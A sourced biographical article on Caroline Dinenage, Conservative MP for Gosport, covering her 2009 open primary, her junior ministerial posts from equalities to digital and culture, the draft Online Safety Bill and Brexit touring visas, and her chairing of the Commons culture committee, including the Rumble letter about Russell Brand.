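# Caroline Dinenage: Gosport MP, digital minister and chair of the Commons culture committee

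## From a Hampshire business to ministerial office, 1998 to 2020

Dame Caroline Dinenage has been the Conservative MP for Gosport, on the Hampshire coast, since 2010. She chairs the House of Commons committee on digital policy, culture, media and sport. She held junior ministerial posts in five policy areas between 2015 and 2021, the last as Minister of State for Digital and Culture.

British government departments have three ranks of minister. The Secretary of State runs the department and normally sits in the cabinet. Next come the Ministers of State, and then the Parliamentary Under-Secretaries of State. Each junior minister takes a share of the department's work and answers for it in Parliament, but usually needs the agreement of the Secretary of State, the Treasury and the prime minister's office at 10 Downing Street (Number 10) to do anything expensive. A Parliamentary Private Secretary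 (PPS) is an MP who assists a minister without extra pay, often as a first step towards becoming one. Dinenage has held all of these positions except Secretary of State.

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a department, takes evidence and publishes recommendations, which the government need not accept. Dinenage's committee scrutinises the culture department and the public bodies attached to it, including the BBC, according to UK Parliament's page *Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee*.

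### Signs, floods and a council seat

Dinenage started her company at 19, before she went to university. Official biographies call it a manufacturing business. According to the woman&home interview *Caroline Dinenage*, her mother ran a firm that made name badges and owned a machine for cutting vinyl, which Dinenage used to make signs for vehicles and shop windows. She took a degree in politics and English at Swansea University and, according to her website, ran the company for more than 20 years.

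Dinenage entered politics after complaining about flooding in Hambledon, the village where she grew up, to a client who turned out to chair the local Conservatives. He needed a candidate for the coming council elections and suggested that she stand. She won the seat in May 1998 and served on Winchester's council until 2003. She told woman&home that she was the youngest councillor in the city's thousand-year history, though the claim on her website covers only the district council.

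Dinenage first stood for Parliament at the 2005 general election, when she came second in Portsmouth South with 33.5% of the vote, behind the sitting Liberal Democrat MP, Mike Hancock.

### The Gosport primary of December 2009

Dinenage later said that Gosport was the seat she had always wanted and that she had not expected it to become available. It did so because of the 2009 expenses scandal, when the press published MPs' claims on public funds. Sir Peter Viggers, Gosport's Conservative MP, had tried to claim £1,645 for a floating duck house, but officials refused and he paid for it himself. He had also sought about £30,000 for gardening over three years, and the party leader, David Cameron, told him not to stand again, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Expense scandal widens with duck-hut disclosure* (2009).

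Local party members normally choose a Conservative candidate, and in a safe seat that choice largely decides who becomes MP. In Gosport, under pressure to show that it had heard the public's anger, the party instead held a postal primary open to every registered voter, whatever party they supported. The political scientist Dean McSweeney describes the process in *Primary Elections for Britain*. The party cut 190 applications to six and then to four. Every elector received a ballot paper by post with a prepaid envelope, and had about three weeks to return it. Candidates were asked to spend no more than £200 on their campaigns. They stood at the ferry terminal, held up placards beside a commuter road and took questions at a public meeting of around 400 people.

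Dinenage won with 4,892 votes, or 38.6%. James Bethell, who ran a London communications agency, took 2,965 (23.4%); Sam Gyimah, who ran a training business, took 2,867 (22.6%); and Julia Manning, the head of a health think tank, took 1,935 (15.3%). There were 12,659 valid votes, a turnout of 17.8%.

Dinenage had the support of roughly 7% of Gosport's electors, which is not much of a mandate. But McSweeney puts participation in the party's postal primaries at 35 to 50 times that in the usual selection by members.

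The obvious explanation for why voters preferred her is that she was local, but nobody surveyed them. She presented herself as "Local businesswoman, navy wife and mum", and two of her three rivals worked in London businesses with no evident tie to the town. Blackburn called her the "local girl" in *Another vindication of open primaries*, a blog post for *The Spectator*. Some party members in Gosport were less impressed, since none of the shortlisted candidates came from the borough itself. Dinenage lived in East Hampshire, and all four candidates promised to move to the constituency if they won.

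Gosport's was the second primary of this kind, though some accounts call it the first. The Conservatives had run one in Totnes, Devon, in August 2009, which Sarah Wollaston, a GP, won. The Independent's *Tories announce winner of first open primary* reported it as the first postal vote of an entire constituency to pick a parliamentary candidate. There were no others before the 2010 election, and they were expensive, at about £40,000 each. According to the Institute for Government's *Primary colours*, the coalition government that took office in 2010 promised public money for 200 more and then lost interest.

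McSweeney doubted that being selected by the whole electorate would make British MPs feel less bound to their party, because the party still controlled the shortlist and, more importantly, promotion. Dinenage's career fits his prediction well enough, as she became a minister five years after entering the Commons.

### Five elections and five years on the back benches

She has won Gosport at every general election since. The figures below come from UK Parliament's *Caroline Dinenage Elections won*.

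| General election | Votes | Share | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | 24,300 | 51.8% | 14,413 |
| 7 May 2015 | 26,364 | 55.3% | 17,098 |
| 8 June 2017 | 30,647 | 61.9% | 17,211 |
| 12 December 2019 | 32,226 | 66.5% | 23,278 |
| 4 July 2024 | 17,830 | 40.3% | 6,054 |

Her share of the vote rose three times in a row, then fell by 26 points in 2024, when the Conservatives lost office. Her 2024 majority was 6,054, based on the 11,776 votes that the constituency page *Gosport* lists for Labour's Edward Batterbury, who came second. The figure of 6,066 that also appears online is wrong.

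Her early work in Parliament focused mostly on her constituency and small firms. She worked with local partners to secure an enterprise zone, where the government offers businesses tax relief and simpler planning rules, at the disused Daedalus airfield in Lee-on-the-Solent. It was established in August 2011. She also campaigned for a medal for the sailors who had escorted supply convoys to the Soviet Union through Arctic waters in the Second World War, and the government created one, the Arctic Star. Her website fairly counts both as successes, though veterans had been asking for the medal long before she became an MP.

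Dinenage sat on the Business, Innovation and Skills Committee from 2012 to 2015 and pressed it to hold an inquiry into poor adult literacy and numeracy. In June 2013, Prime Minister David Cameron made her Small Business Ambassador for the South.

In April 2014 Dinenage became parliamentary private secretary to Nicky Morgan, according to her government biography, *Caroline Dinenage MP*. Morgan was then a Treasury minister who also spoke for the government on women's issues. Morgan soon became Education Secretary and kept responsibility for women and equalities. Dinenage covered equalities, the only part of her first ministerial job for which she had any preparation.

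### Women, equalities and family justice, 2015 to 2016

After the 2015 election, Dinenage became a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State working across two departments, with equalities attached to Education and the rest of her role at the Ministry of Justice. TheyWorkForYou's *Caroline Dinenage*, a record of MPs' offices, dates the job from 8 May 2015 to 17 July 2016.

For the justice half of the post, the government's page, *Minister for Women*, lists an odd collection of duties: family courts and mediation, women offenders, mental capacity, coroners, burials and cremation. Dinenage had no legal training. In a 2022 interview, the Institute for Government's *Caroline Dinenage*, she said she had never asked a question about justice in the Commons, and that within an hour of her appointment officials wanted her to address the department's staff on her priorities. The interview is the fullest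 account of her years as a junior minister, but she gave it after leaving office, and much of what she says about private meetings has no other source.

One of Dinenage's more tangible results concerned the cremation of babies. Parents in Shropshire and elsewhere had received no ashes after their babies were cremated, although crematoria could often have recovered them with better practice. In July 2016 the government promised to define ashes in law and to change the application forms to record a family's wishes before a cremation. The campaign group Action 4 Ashes praised Dinenage that August for moving quickly. By then she had changed jobs, and her successors were responsible for putting the changes into effect.

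Her main equalities measure was compulsory reporting of the gender pay gap, the difference between what men and women earn on average. Ministers already had a power in equality legislation to make employers publish the figures, but they had held it in reserve and relied on volunteers. Dinenage argued for using it because the firms that volunteered were the ones with little to hide. She consulted businesses at many round tables, and from April 2017 employers with at least 250 staff had to publish the gap in both pay and bonuses. The rule does not require them to close the gap. Dinenage told woman&home that she expected job applicants to use the figures and employers to feel the pressure.

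She also says she started work on no-fault divorce, drawing on her own experience of the old law, under which one spouse often had to accuse the other of bad behaviour. Parliament changed that law only in 2020, under other ministers, so she at most helped start the reform.

### Early years and the 30 hours, 2016 to 2017

When Theresa May replaced Cameron, Dinenage moved fully to the Department for Education, in a post she held from 17 July 2016 to 14 June 2017. Foundation Years, an information site for the childcare sector, reported at the time that she kept equalities and soon took on childcare as well. Her predecessor on childcare was Sam Gyimah, whom she had beaten in the Gosport primary. He met her to hand over the job, and she has said that she sought out her predecessor in every post she took.

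She took over a Conservative manifesto promise to give working parents of three- and four-year-olds in England 30 hours a week of free childcare during term time, up from the 15 hours already available. An Act of Parliament had established the principle, but the details and a firm start date were still missing because the EU referendum and the change of prime minister had delayed everything by about three months.

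Her first task was to find out whether May wanted to go ahead on time or wait a year. By her account, she set out the options at Number 10, and May asked a few pointed questions before deciding on the spot to proceed. Dinenage's officials, used to waiting days for an answer, were astonished.

MPs debated the regulations that followed in committee on 5 December 2016, with Dinenage as the responsible minister. Some biographies date the measure to November 2021, after she had left the government. Under the regulations, families broadly qualified if each parent earned at least the equivalent of 16 hours a week at the minimum wage and neither earned more than £100,000 a year.

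The policy depended on nurseries and childminders agreeing to provide the hours. Many of them said that the government's hourly payment did not cover the cost of a place, so doubling the free hours would double their loss or push them to charge parents more for everything else. The Pre-school Learning Alliance, which represented providers, made this case loudly. As minister, Dinenage repeated the government's reply that childcare spending would rise to a record £6 billion a year by 2020. This did not fully answer the objection, because a larger total can still leave the hourly rate below cost, particularly when the number of hours is also rising.

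She later conceded more to the critics than the government had officially. She told the Institute for Government that there had been real fear that the policy was unworkable as designed, and that after three or four months of talking to providers she had a list of five changes it needed, which she did not specify in the interview. She sent the list to Number 10 in January 2017 and heard nothing for weeks. In early March she was due to speak to several hundred providers at Olympia, in London, and the mood was hostile enough for the organisers to give her a bodyguard. She had five versions of the speech in her handbag, including one she could give if permission never came. Number 10 rang with its approval just before she reached the lectern. She says the audience gave her a standing ovation.

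She uses the story to show how quickly decisions had begun to stall in May's Number 10. It also shows how little freedom a junior minister had. She could work out what was wrong with a policy and persuade the people affected, but still be unable to announce the remedy.

The 30 hours became available across England in September 2017, three months after Dinenage left the department. She had done much of the preparation, and she lists the scheme among the things she delivered. The argument over the hourly rate continued after she left.

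### Work and pensions, 2017 to 2018

May called an early election in June 2017 and lost her majority. Dinenage thinks Number 10 forgot about her in the reshuffle that followed, and believes she was the last person to get a job. She held another post at the lowest ministerial rank, at the Department for Work and Pensions, from 14 June 2017 to 9 January 2018.

According to the government's page *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State for Family Support, Housing and Child Maintenance*, Dinenage's duties ranged from the benefit cap to funeral payments. They included support for housing costs within Universal Credit, the single monthly payment that was replacing six older benefits. One minister had previously overseen all of Universal Credit. The Scottish Federation of Housing Associations noted in *Ministerial appointments at DWP hint at possible shift of emphasis* that the new team split this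 role, with Damian Hinds in charge of the programme and Dinenage responsible for the housing element.

She had a miserable time. She liked her Secretary of State, David Gauke, who met his ministers twice a week and kept them informed, but she disliked the work. She regards herself as someone who can take a brief, sell it to the public and get it done. Instead, she spent six months in meetings with officials on the mechanics of housing support and child maintenance. She remembers speaking at one public event and claims no measure from this period as her own.

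Officials kept proposing to make changes by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that ministers draft and Parliament approves or rejects without amendment. Dinenage had to point out that the government had no majority and might lose the vote. By her own account, she did not feel in command of the subject until a debate in January 2018 on Universal Credit and private renting. During that debate, she received a message on her phone asking her to go straight to Number 10.

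### Care, 2018 to 2020

Dinenage was promoted to Minister of State at the newly renamed Department of Health and Social Care on 9 January 2018 and held the post until 13 February 2020. Social care is help with daily life, such as washing, dressing and eating, for people who need it because of age, illness or disability. In England local councils arrange much of it, and unlike treatment on the National Health Service, it is free only to people with limited means.

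Dinenage was the first care minister since 2016 to hold the rank of Minister of State, although the Institute for Government's interviewer described her as the first person ever to do so. Pring (2016), in *Downgrading social care minister ‘is serious backward step’*, lists four earlier care ministers who held that rank before May gave the work to a more junior minister, a decision that drew heavy criticism. The learning disability charity Hft, which had campaigned for the rank to be restored, welcomed the change. Readers commenting at Community Care, a magazine for social workers, were scornful, and one thought the upgrade no more useful than the department's longer name.

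Besides care, she was also responsible for patient safety, dementia, autism, learning disabilities and, for a time, community health services. She found the size of the brief terrifying, and has since said that this was the department where she had most effect.

When Dinenage arrived, there was already a draft of the Carers Action Plan, which concerned people who look after a relative or friend unpaid. She took it home for a weekend and found nothing on children who care for a parent, time off work for caring, or carers' benefits. Officials told her that those subjects belonged to other departments, which had declined to take part. She messaged the relevant minister in each department on WhatsApp and brought them together within a week. The plan was published in June 2018, three or four weeks late by her reckoning, with seven departments signed up.

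Such a plan commits departments to a list of actions but gives carers no new legal rights. One of the gaps Dinenage had spotted was the lack of a right to take leave for caring. Creating that right required an Act of Parliament, which came in 2023. Dinenage, by then a backbencher, sat on the committee that examined the bill.

Dinenage is proudest of the requirement for health and care staff to be trained in learning disability and autism. Official reviews of the deaths of people with learning disabilities had recommended that all staff be trained in how to treat them. Paula McGowan, whose teenage son Oliver died in hospital in 2016, was campaigning for the same thing. Dinenage says that the medical profession and her own civil servants resisted the idea, and that she pushed it through and widened it to cover autism. She set out the government's plans in November 2019, and the requirement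 became law in 2022, after she had left the government. She said that year that it could save lives, which is plausible, but it was too early for anyone to have measured its effect.

Dinenage made no progress on the largest question in her portfolio, how to pay for social care. The government had promised a green paper, a document setting out proposals for consultation, but kept postponing it. Charities, councils and opposition MPs complained that people were going without help, or selling their homes to pay for it, while ministers put off the decision. Dinenage had worked through the options with advisers including Andrew Dilnot, the economist who had led an earlier official review of care funding. She maintains that a paper was ready and that it covered the organisation of the whole system as well as funding.

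In 2022 Dinenage largely accepted her critics' charge but placed the blame higher up in government. She told the Institute for Government that every workable reform needed a lot of money and political courage, and so needed the Treasury and Number 10, which her department could not direct. Both of the Secretaries of State she served there wanted a solution. Boris Johnson's arrival as prime minister in July 2019 seemed to revive the subject, until Brexit took up all the attention of the centre of government. Her explanation is convenient for a former care minister, but it is hard to fault, given that governments of both main parties had failed at the same task before her.

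The green paper had still not appeared when Johnson moved her to the culture department on 13 February 2020. She had wanted to work there for years, but she was heartbroken to leave her old department. The reshuffle gave her no time for goodbyes. Someone put her belongings in a box, and a car took her to the new job.

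## Minister of State for Digital and Culture, and the return to the back benches, 2020 to 2023

Dinenage joined the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) less than six weeks before the first national lockdown and stayed until 15 September 2021. Oliver Dowden was her Secretary of State throughout. Boris Johnson appointed them both on the same day and moved Dowden in the reshuffle in which she left.

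### A brief shared among five ministers

Several of the five ministers under Dowden shared digital policy. DCMS (2020) published a list of responsibilities four days after Dinenage's appointment. She covered online harms, digital and technology policy, digital skills, the creative industries, the arts, libraries and museums. John Whittingdale, the other Minister of State, covered the media and data. Matt Warman, a more junior minister, covered broadband, mobile coverage, the telecoms supply chain and cyber security.

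Online harms had previously been Warman's responsibility, according to the government's page *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Digital and Broadband)*, so it passed to a minister one rank higher when Dinenage took it over. She also took over music from Nigel Adams, according to Music Week's *DCMS minister Caroline Dinenage takes responsibility for music sector*.

The February 2020 list does not mention artificial intelligence under any minister's name. A later list of her duties, *Minister of State (Minister for Digital and Culture)*, does not mention it either, and it adds heritage and the Queen's Platinum Jubilee but drops digital and technology policy. Digital and technology policy could have included AI, but its presence in the earlier list is not evidence that she ran AI policy. The government published its National AI Strategy on 22 September 2021, a week after she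 left the post.

### The draft Online Safety Bill

The most important legislation in her brief originated in April 2019, before she took the post, when Theresa May's government proposed a duty of care for internet platforms. This would legally oblige them to take reasonable steps to protect their users from harm. A regulator would judge whether a company had adequate systems for finding and dealing with risks, rather than rule on individual posts.

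The government settled most of the design in its response to the consultation, published in December 2020. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, would enforce the duty, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. All the companies covered would have to act against illegal material, and those whose services children were likely to use would also have to protect them from other harmful content. The largest platforms would also have to state in their terms of service how they treated material that was legal but could harm adults, and keep to those terms.

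DCMS turned this into a draft Online Safety Bill, published on 12 May 2021. Some biographies date the draft to November 2021, which would place it after her departure. Publishing a bill in draft lets MPs and peers examine it before the government introduces it, and a joint committee was doing so when she left office.

Critics objected most loudly to the duty on legal content. Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, and the Conservative MP David Davis argued that people should be free to type anything they could lawfully say. They thought a company facing a fine of 10% of its turnover would probably delete too much, because nobody would fine it for removing a lawful post. Dinenage's department replied that, for adults, the bill required platforms only to be clear and consistent about their own rules, not to remove lawful material. The draft also protected journalism and political debate.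 These provisions answered the objection on paper but did little to reduce the incentive to delete too much. Later ministers dropped the duty for adults in November 2022.

Other critics wanted the law to go further and faster. Some MPs blamed anonymous accounts for much online abuse. Parallel Parliament's *Online Anonymity* (2021) shows that Dinenage answered for the government when they debated the subject on 13 January 2021. The draft bill did not ban anonymity. The eventual Act requires the largest platforms to offer adults a way to verify their identity, but users can decline.

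In 2020 Dinenage could not promise a House of Lords committee that a bill would reach Parliament the following year. Lord Puttnam, who chaired the committee, warned that the law might not take effect until 2024. The Online Safety Act passed in October 2023, but Ofcom could not enforce the first of the Act's main safety duties until March 2025. Dinenage can fairly claim some credit for the draft, but other ministers took the bill through Parliament and changed it considerably.

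### The arts in the pandemic

Lockdown closed theatres, concert halls, museums and music venues almost overnight. In July 2020 the government announced £1.57 billion of support for culture, most of it distributed through the Culture Recovery Fund. Dinenage called the package "unprecedented" in her Commons statement of 19 January 2021, and no earlier British government had spent a comparable sum on rescuing the arts.

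The fund's grants and loans to organisations kept many buildings and companies going, but it paid nothing directly to the freelance performers and technicians who worked in them. They had to rely on the Treasury's scheme for the self-employed, which excluded people who had recently started out and those who earned less than half their income from self-employment. This was a serious gap in an industry where, as Deborah Annetts of the Incorporated Society of Musicians (ISM) told MPs, even the players in the London Symphony Orchestra are freelance.

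Film and television recovered sooner. The government agreed to compensate productions for losses caused by Covid, because commercial insurers would not. Dinenage told MPs that spending on film and high-end television in the UK reached £1.2 billion in the last quarter of 2020, the second-highest quarterly figure ever. She credited the scheme and the industry's work.

### Visas for touring musicians

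Until the end of 2020, British musicians could play anywhere in the European Union (EU) without a visa or a work permit. The trade agreement that followed Brexit did not replace this arrangement, so each EU country applied its own rules to visiting British performers. France required neither document for short engagements. Spain was much harder, and Annetts put the cost of the paperwork for a one-night performance there at £600.

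The British government blamed the EU. In *Entertainers*, a written answer to Parliament, Dinenage (2021) said the UK had proposed adding musicians, artists and their staff to the list of short-term business visitors who need no work permit, but the EU had refused. EU officials said they had offered visa-free short stays for performers, as they usually did in agreements with other countries, and the UK had rejected the offer.

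On 16 February 2021, Dinenage defended the UK's decision before the Commons culture committee, which she now chairs. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021) on creative workers' visas, she said the EU's offer was not legally binding, left out technical crew and did nothing about work permits. She also objected to its coverage of "ad hoc" performances, which the UK's negotiators took to mean one-off events. In return, the UK would have had to grant all EU citizens a permanent waiver for short stays, which she said no other G7 country had done.

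The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Each side had rejected the other's proposal, but one proposal dealt with visas, which let performers enter a country, and the other with work permits, which let them work there. Annetts thought a visa waiver would have removed about half of the sector's problems, so Dinenage was right that it would not have been enough, though it would have given musicians much more than they got.

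The government's decision to rely on the rules for short-term business visitors is harder to defend, because the ISM had warned officials that those rules would not cover people paid to perform for the public. Dinenage answered that the EU's existing agreements exempted some people who provide a service directly, such as after-sales technicians, so the list of exemptions could have been extended. She also dismissed the ISM's reading of the EU offer as largely guesswork by people who had not been in the room, but added that she had not been there either.

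The business department had negotiated on visas and work permits, and the transport department on lorries. DCMS had told them what the arts needed but heard little back until the talks ended. Its working group on touring first met in January 2021, after the deal was done. The committee's chair, Julian Knight, called DCMS a "Cinderella Department". Dinenage did not accept the description and said her department's role was to bring the others together.

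She told the MPs that her department was "straining every sinew", but confirmed that no formal talks with any EU country were under way. John Nicolson, a Scottish National Party MP, asked her what a visa for a single night in Spain cost, and she did not know. When asked whether the industry deserved an apology, she said they should first see how the government worked through the problems.

Her position on a new deal with the EU was also unclear. She told the committee that her door remained open if the EU wished to reconsider, but The Press and Journal reported her saying that the government had little "appetite" for renegotiating an EU-wide solution. She thought agreements with individual countries were more likely to succeed. The committee understood from her that Lord Frost, a Cabinet Office minister, would oversee those negotiations. When Frost withdrew from a hearing later that year,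 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee complained publicly that it had been difficult to get any of his time.

The working group settled some practical points. The tax authority, HMRC, confirmed to it in February that musicians could carry portable instruments across the border without a carnet, a customs document for goods that will return home. Annetts said musicians had been asking about this for two years and a carnet for a valuable violin could cost up to £1,000. In August 2021 DCMS announced that 19 EU countries allowed at least some short tours without visas or permits, but critics replied that this mostly described existing rules.

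Lorries remained a problem because a British vehicle carrying a band's equipment could now make only two further trips inside the EU before returning home. This ruled out an ordinary tour of several countries. Dinenage agreed that the limit was very difficult for hauliers and referred the committee to the Department for Transport.

In June 2021 Dinenage replied to a letter about touring addressed to Johnson. In her reply, *Letter from Caroline Dinenage* (2021), she described herself as "the Minister responsible for this policy area", but other departments held the power to negotiate.

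### What she told the committee about streaming

Five weeks after the session on visas, Dinenage appeared before the same committee again, for its inquiry into music streaming. Successful artists had told the MPs that their streaming income did not cover their rent. Copyright law is part of the reason. When a radio station plays a recording, the performers, including session musicians, are entitled to a share of the fee. Streaming comes under a different right, which performers normally sign over to a record label, so session musicians usually earn nothing from streams.

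In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021) on streaming, Dinenage agreed that artists needed fair pay and said that a musician's contribution was the same on either medium. She would not say what a fair division of the money would be, explaining that the industry itself was split and that she did not feel qualified to judge. The head of the Intellectual Property Office told the MPs that the law on streaming was fit for purpose.

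Several MPs thought the three largest record companies had too much power. Dinenage thought this too simple, because artists could now reach listeners without a big label, and she gave the rappers Stormzy and AJ Tracey as examples. The argument has some force, though the success of a few stars does not show that most musicians can do the same. When Julie Elliott, a Labour MP, asked Dinenage whether she would support an investigation by the Competition and Markets Authority, Dinenage answered, "Yes, of course."

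The committee also asked about the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which gave creators stronger claims to payment and which the UK had decided not to adopt. Dinenage said that Britain already had "one of the best copyright frameworks in the world". Parts of the music industry supported the directive, but film and technology companies had opposed it, and she preferred to see how it worked in Europe before deciding anything. She was much more cautious here than she would later be on creators' rights as chair. One of her officials reminded the MPs that another department was responsible for copyright law, so the decision was not really hers.

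The committee's report, published on 15 July 2021, called for a "complete reset" of streaming and a legal right to a more equal share of the revenue, according to *DCMS House of Commons Select Committee publishes follow-up Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The government responded on 22 September, after Dinenage had left office. Four years later the Culture Secretary wrote to her, as chair of the committee, to announce measures by the record labels to raise artists' earnings. In the letter, *New label-led measures to boost earnings for UK artists*, Nandy (2025) credited the 2021 report with helping to bring them about.

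### Dismissal and damehood

Johnson dismissed Dinenage in the reshuffle of September 2021, after more than six consecutive years as a minister under three prime ministers. Lord Parkinson took over the arts, and Julia Lopez took on the creative industries, together with data and telecoms, as Minister of State for Media, Data, and Digital Infrastructure.

Less than four months later she became a dame. The official notice of 31 December 2021, *Political Honours conferred* (2021), gave the reason as "For public and political service", which is too general to show which part of her work, if any, earned the award. The notice listed only one other person, Robert Buckland, whom Johnson had dismissed as Justice Secretary in the same reshuffle. ConservativeHome's *Two former ministers and senior backbenchers honoured* (2022) treated the two honours as examples of Johnson's generosity with patronage.

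As a backbencher, Dinenage campaigned for earlier diagnosis of childhood cancer, more research into it and better care for children in hospital. She campaigned with the mother of Sophie Fairall, a ten-year-old from her constituency who had died of a rare cancer in September 2021, and led a Commons debate on childhood cancer in April 2022.

### Outside interests

On 1 March 2022, Dinenage joined the board of LNT Care Developments Group, a Yorkshire company that builds care homes and sells them to operators and investors. The MPs' register of interests (UK Parliament, 2024) lists her as an independent non-executive director, though some biographies call her the company's chair.

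The job paid £30,000 a year for 15 hours a month until April 2023, when the pay rose to £50,000 for about 25 hours a month, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests*. Both rates are about £167 an hour. The job was still on the register in late April 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Register of interests*.

Dinenage's post at LNT, a care-home builder, raised a question about influence because she had been care minister. Former ministers must consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, a watchdog, before taking a job within two years of leaving office, and she did so. She disclosed that she had visited one of LNT's homes in July 2019, during a tour of care providers in North Yorkshire, and said she had made no decisions specific to the company. The committee's *Advice letter* (2022) found no evidence that the post was a reward. It noted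 that two years had passed since she was care minister and that neither of her last two departments had any concerns.

Under the watchdog's conditions, she could not use privileged information from her time in office, and until September 2023 she could not lobby the government for LNT or advise the company on government contracts. The watchdog had no power to punish a breach, but there is no sign that she broke the conditions.

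She has also accepted hospitality from industries that her committee examines. The BPI, which represents British record labels, gave her tickets to the BRIT Awards in 2024, 2025 and 2026, worth a total of £10,081.50. In June 2023, when she had been chair for less than six weeks, she attended the Glastonbury Festival as a guest of YouTube, with two tickets and accommodation from Google worth £3,302. MPs may accept such gifts if they declare them, as she did. The labels and Google have been on opposite sides of the argument over AI and copyright, so the hospitality does not suggest that one side bought her favour.

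## Chairing the culture committee since 2023

MPs first elected Dinenage as chair on 17 May 2023. Her term ended on 30 May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for the general election, and she returned unopposed that September. UK Parliament's *Dame Caroline Dinenage* dates her second term from 9 September and gives no end date. She was still chair at the start of December 2026.

### The contest of May 2023

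The vacancy arose after Julian Knight, the chair who had questioned Dinenage about touring visas in 2021, said in December 2022 he would stay away from Parliament until the Metropolitan Police had resolved a complaint about him. The committee agreed in January that Damian Green would act as chair in his absence, as Mann reported in *Green named acting DCMS Committee Chair* (2023).

Knight called the accusation "false and malicious". The Conservatives had suspended him from their parliamentary party, and their whips cited further complaints. According to PoliticsHome, he decided not to ask for readmission and so lost the chair, which only a Conservative could hold. The Commons learned of his resignation on 24 April (Hansard, 2023).

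Only Conservatives could stand for the vacant post, and each candidate needed the support of 15 party colleagues, according to Mann's *MPs to vote on Media Select Committee Chair* (2023). But the whole House could vote, so a candidate with friends in other parties had an advantage.

Both of Dinenage's opponents had run the committee before. Green, a former First Secretary of State, had been acting chair for four months. Damian Collins had chaired it from 2016 to 2019 and later led the joint committee that examined the draft Online Safety Bill.

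According to *Caroline Dinenage elected chairwoman of Culture, Media and Sport Committee* (Bet, 2023), MPs cast 384 votes, one of them invalid. They could rank the candidates, and a candidate needed 192 votes, just over half of the 383 valid ones, to win outright. Dinenage got 198 on the first count, so second preferences did not affect the result. The ballot was secret, so it is impossible to tell how much of her support came from outside her own party.

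### Why nobody stood against her in 2024

After a general election, the parties divide the committee chairs roughly in proportion to their seats in the Commons. They negotiate which party chairs each committee, and only that party's MPs can stand for the post. The Conservatives lost office in July 2024 but kept the culture chair.

Dinenage said on her website that she ran unopposed but did not say why. The most likely reason is that few people were left to oppose her. The election had reduced the Conservatives to 121 MPs, and the party needed many of them as shadow ministers, who do not normally chair select committees. Green and Collins had both lost their seats. Dinenage had kept hers, though with a much smaller majority, and had a year's experience as chair.

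### What a chair can do

The members of a select committee decide together what to investigate and recommend. The chair leads those discussions, runs the hearings and writes to ministers, regulators and companies on the committee's behalf. Most of the current members are Labour MPs, so Dinenage needs support from the governing party to publish a report.

Committees can order people in the UK to attend, though they nearly always invite them first. The sanction for refusing is weak. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to give evidence to the culture committee when Collins chaired it, and in 2019 the Commons only admonished him. Ministers normally reply to a committee's report within two months, but they can reject everything in it.

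A committee can still draw attention to subjects that ministers have neglected. At the end of 2024, Dinenage's committee started State of Play, an inquiry into topics suggested by the public. The latest call for ideas produced more than 150 suggestions, according to the committee's *DCMS Committee announces fresh State of Play sessions on press freedom* (2026). The committee chose five, including football academies, the protection of journalists in conflict zones and the selection of Britain's Eurovision entry.

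The committee says earlier sessions led ministers to meet the live comedy industry and started talks on funding for elite deaf athletes. These results are modest, but neither group had been getting much attention. Another session covered the problems artists face when touring in the EU, which Dinenage had been unable to solve as a minister.

### A levy on arena tickets

In May 2024, the month Dinenage's first term ended, the committee backed a levy on arena and stadium concert tickets to support small music venues, which were closing in large numbers. The MPs also wanted a cut in VAT on tickets. Dinenage said the levy was needed "urgently", according to the live events magazine Access All Areas.

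The committee wanted the industry to set up the levy itself, and ministers to impose one if it didn't. In November 2024 the new Labour government supported a voluntary levy and pressed the industry to introduce it, but did not legislate. This was a partial success for the committee, since ministers had accepted the principle but a small venue's income from the levy would depend on whether promoters and performers chose to contribute.

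When Dinenage was re-elected that September, Jon Collins, chief executive of the trade body LIVE, welcomed the continuity and said there was "unfinished business on grassroots music". LIVE represents both large promoters and small venues, so she had at least some goodwill among the people who would have to collect the money.

### The letter to Rumble

Dinenage's most controversial act as chair was a letter she sent in September 2023. Channel 4 and The Sunday Times had just published allegations of rape and sexual assault against the comedian Russell Brand, who denied them. YouTube stopped him earning money from his videos. He also had 1.4 million followers on Rumble, a rival video site that promotes itself as a home for free speech.

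Dinenage wrote to Rumble's chief executive, Chris Pavlovski, to ask whether Brand could make money from his content on the site and, if so, whether the company would follow YouTube in suspending his earnings. Rumble refused and published its reply. According to ITV News' *Rumble platform rejects 'disturbing' letter from MPs querying monetisation of Russell Brand* (2023), the company deplored sexual assault but said that the allegations had nothing to do with what Brand posted on its platform and that it would not "join a cancel culture mob".

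Critics accused her of setting a "dangerous precedent", Cooke reported in *MP slammed for 'dangerous' cancel culture after demanding Rumble blacklists Russell Brand* (2023) for the GB News website. The online magazine spiked had already objected to YouTube acting as judge and jury, and its article *The casual authoritarianism of Caroline Dinenage* (2023) accused MPs of wanting to punish Brand as well.

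Her critics had the better of this argument. The extracts quoted in The Independent's *Rumble releases explosive letter defending Russell Brand against ‘cancel culture mob’* were questions, and she had no power to make Rumble do anything. But it was fairly obvious which answer she wanted, and a company may well take such a question from a senior politician as a threat. No court had considered the allegations. Her old department had promised to leave adults' lawful posts to the platforms, but she was pressing one over Brand's income from posts that nobody had shown to be unlawful.

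The committee contacted Rumble about Brand and also asked X, formerly Twitter, whether its owner, Elon Musk, had personally intervened over Brand's status on the site.

### GB News

In July 2023, two months after her election as chair, Dinenage hosted a drinks event for GB News, a right-leaning television channel. Critics complained of a conflict of interest because her committee examines broadcasting and the work of Ofcom, which regulates the channel.

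In the same week as the Rumble letter, Dinenage wrote to GB News's chief executive, Angelos Frangopoulos, about Bev Turner, a presenter who had publicly supported Brand and then fronted coverage of the allegations against him. She warned that this potentially "undermines any perception of due impartiality" (Tobitt, 2023, *GB News impartiality undermined by Bev Turner support for Russell Brand*). She also asked whether the channel was investigating allegations about another presenter, Dan Wootton.

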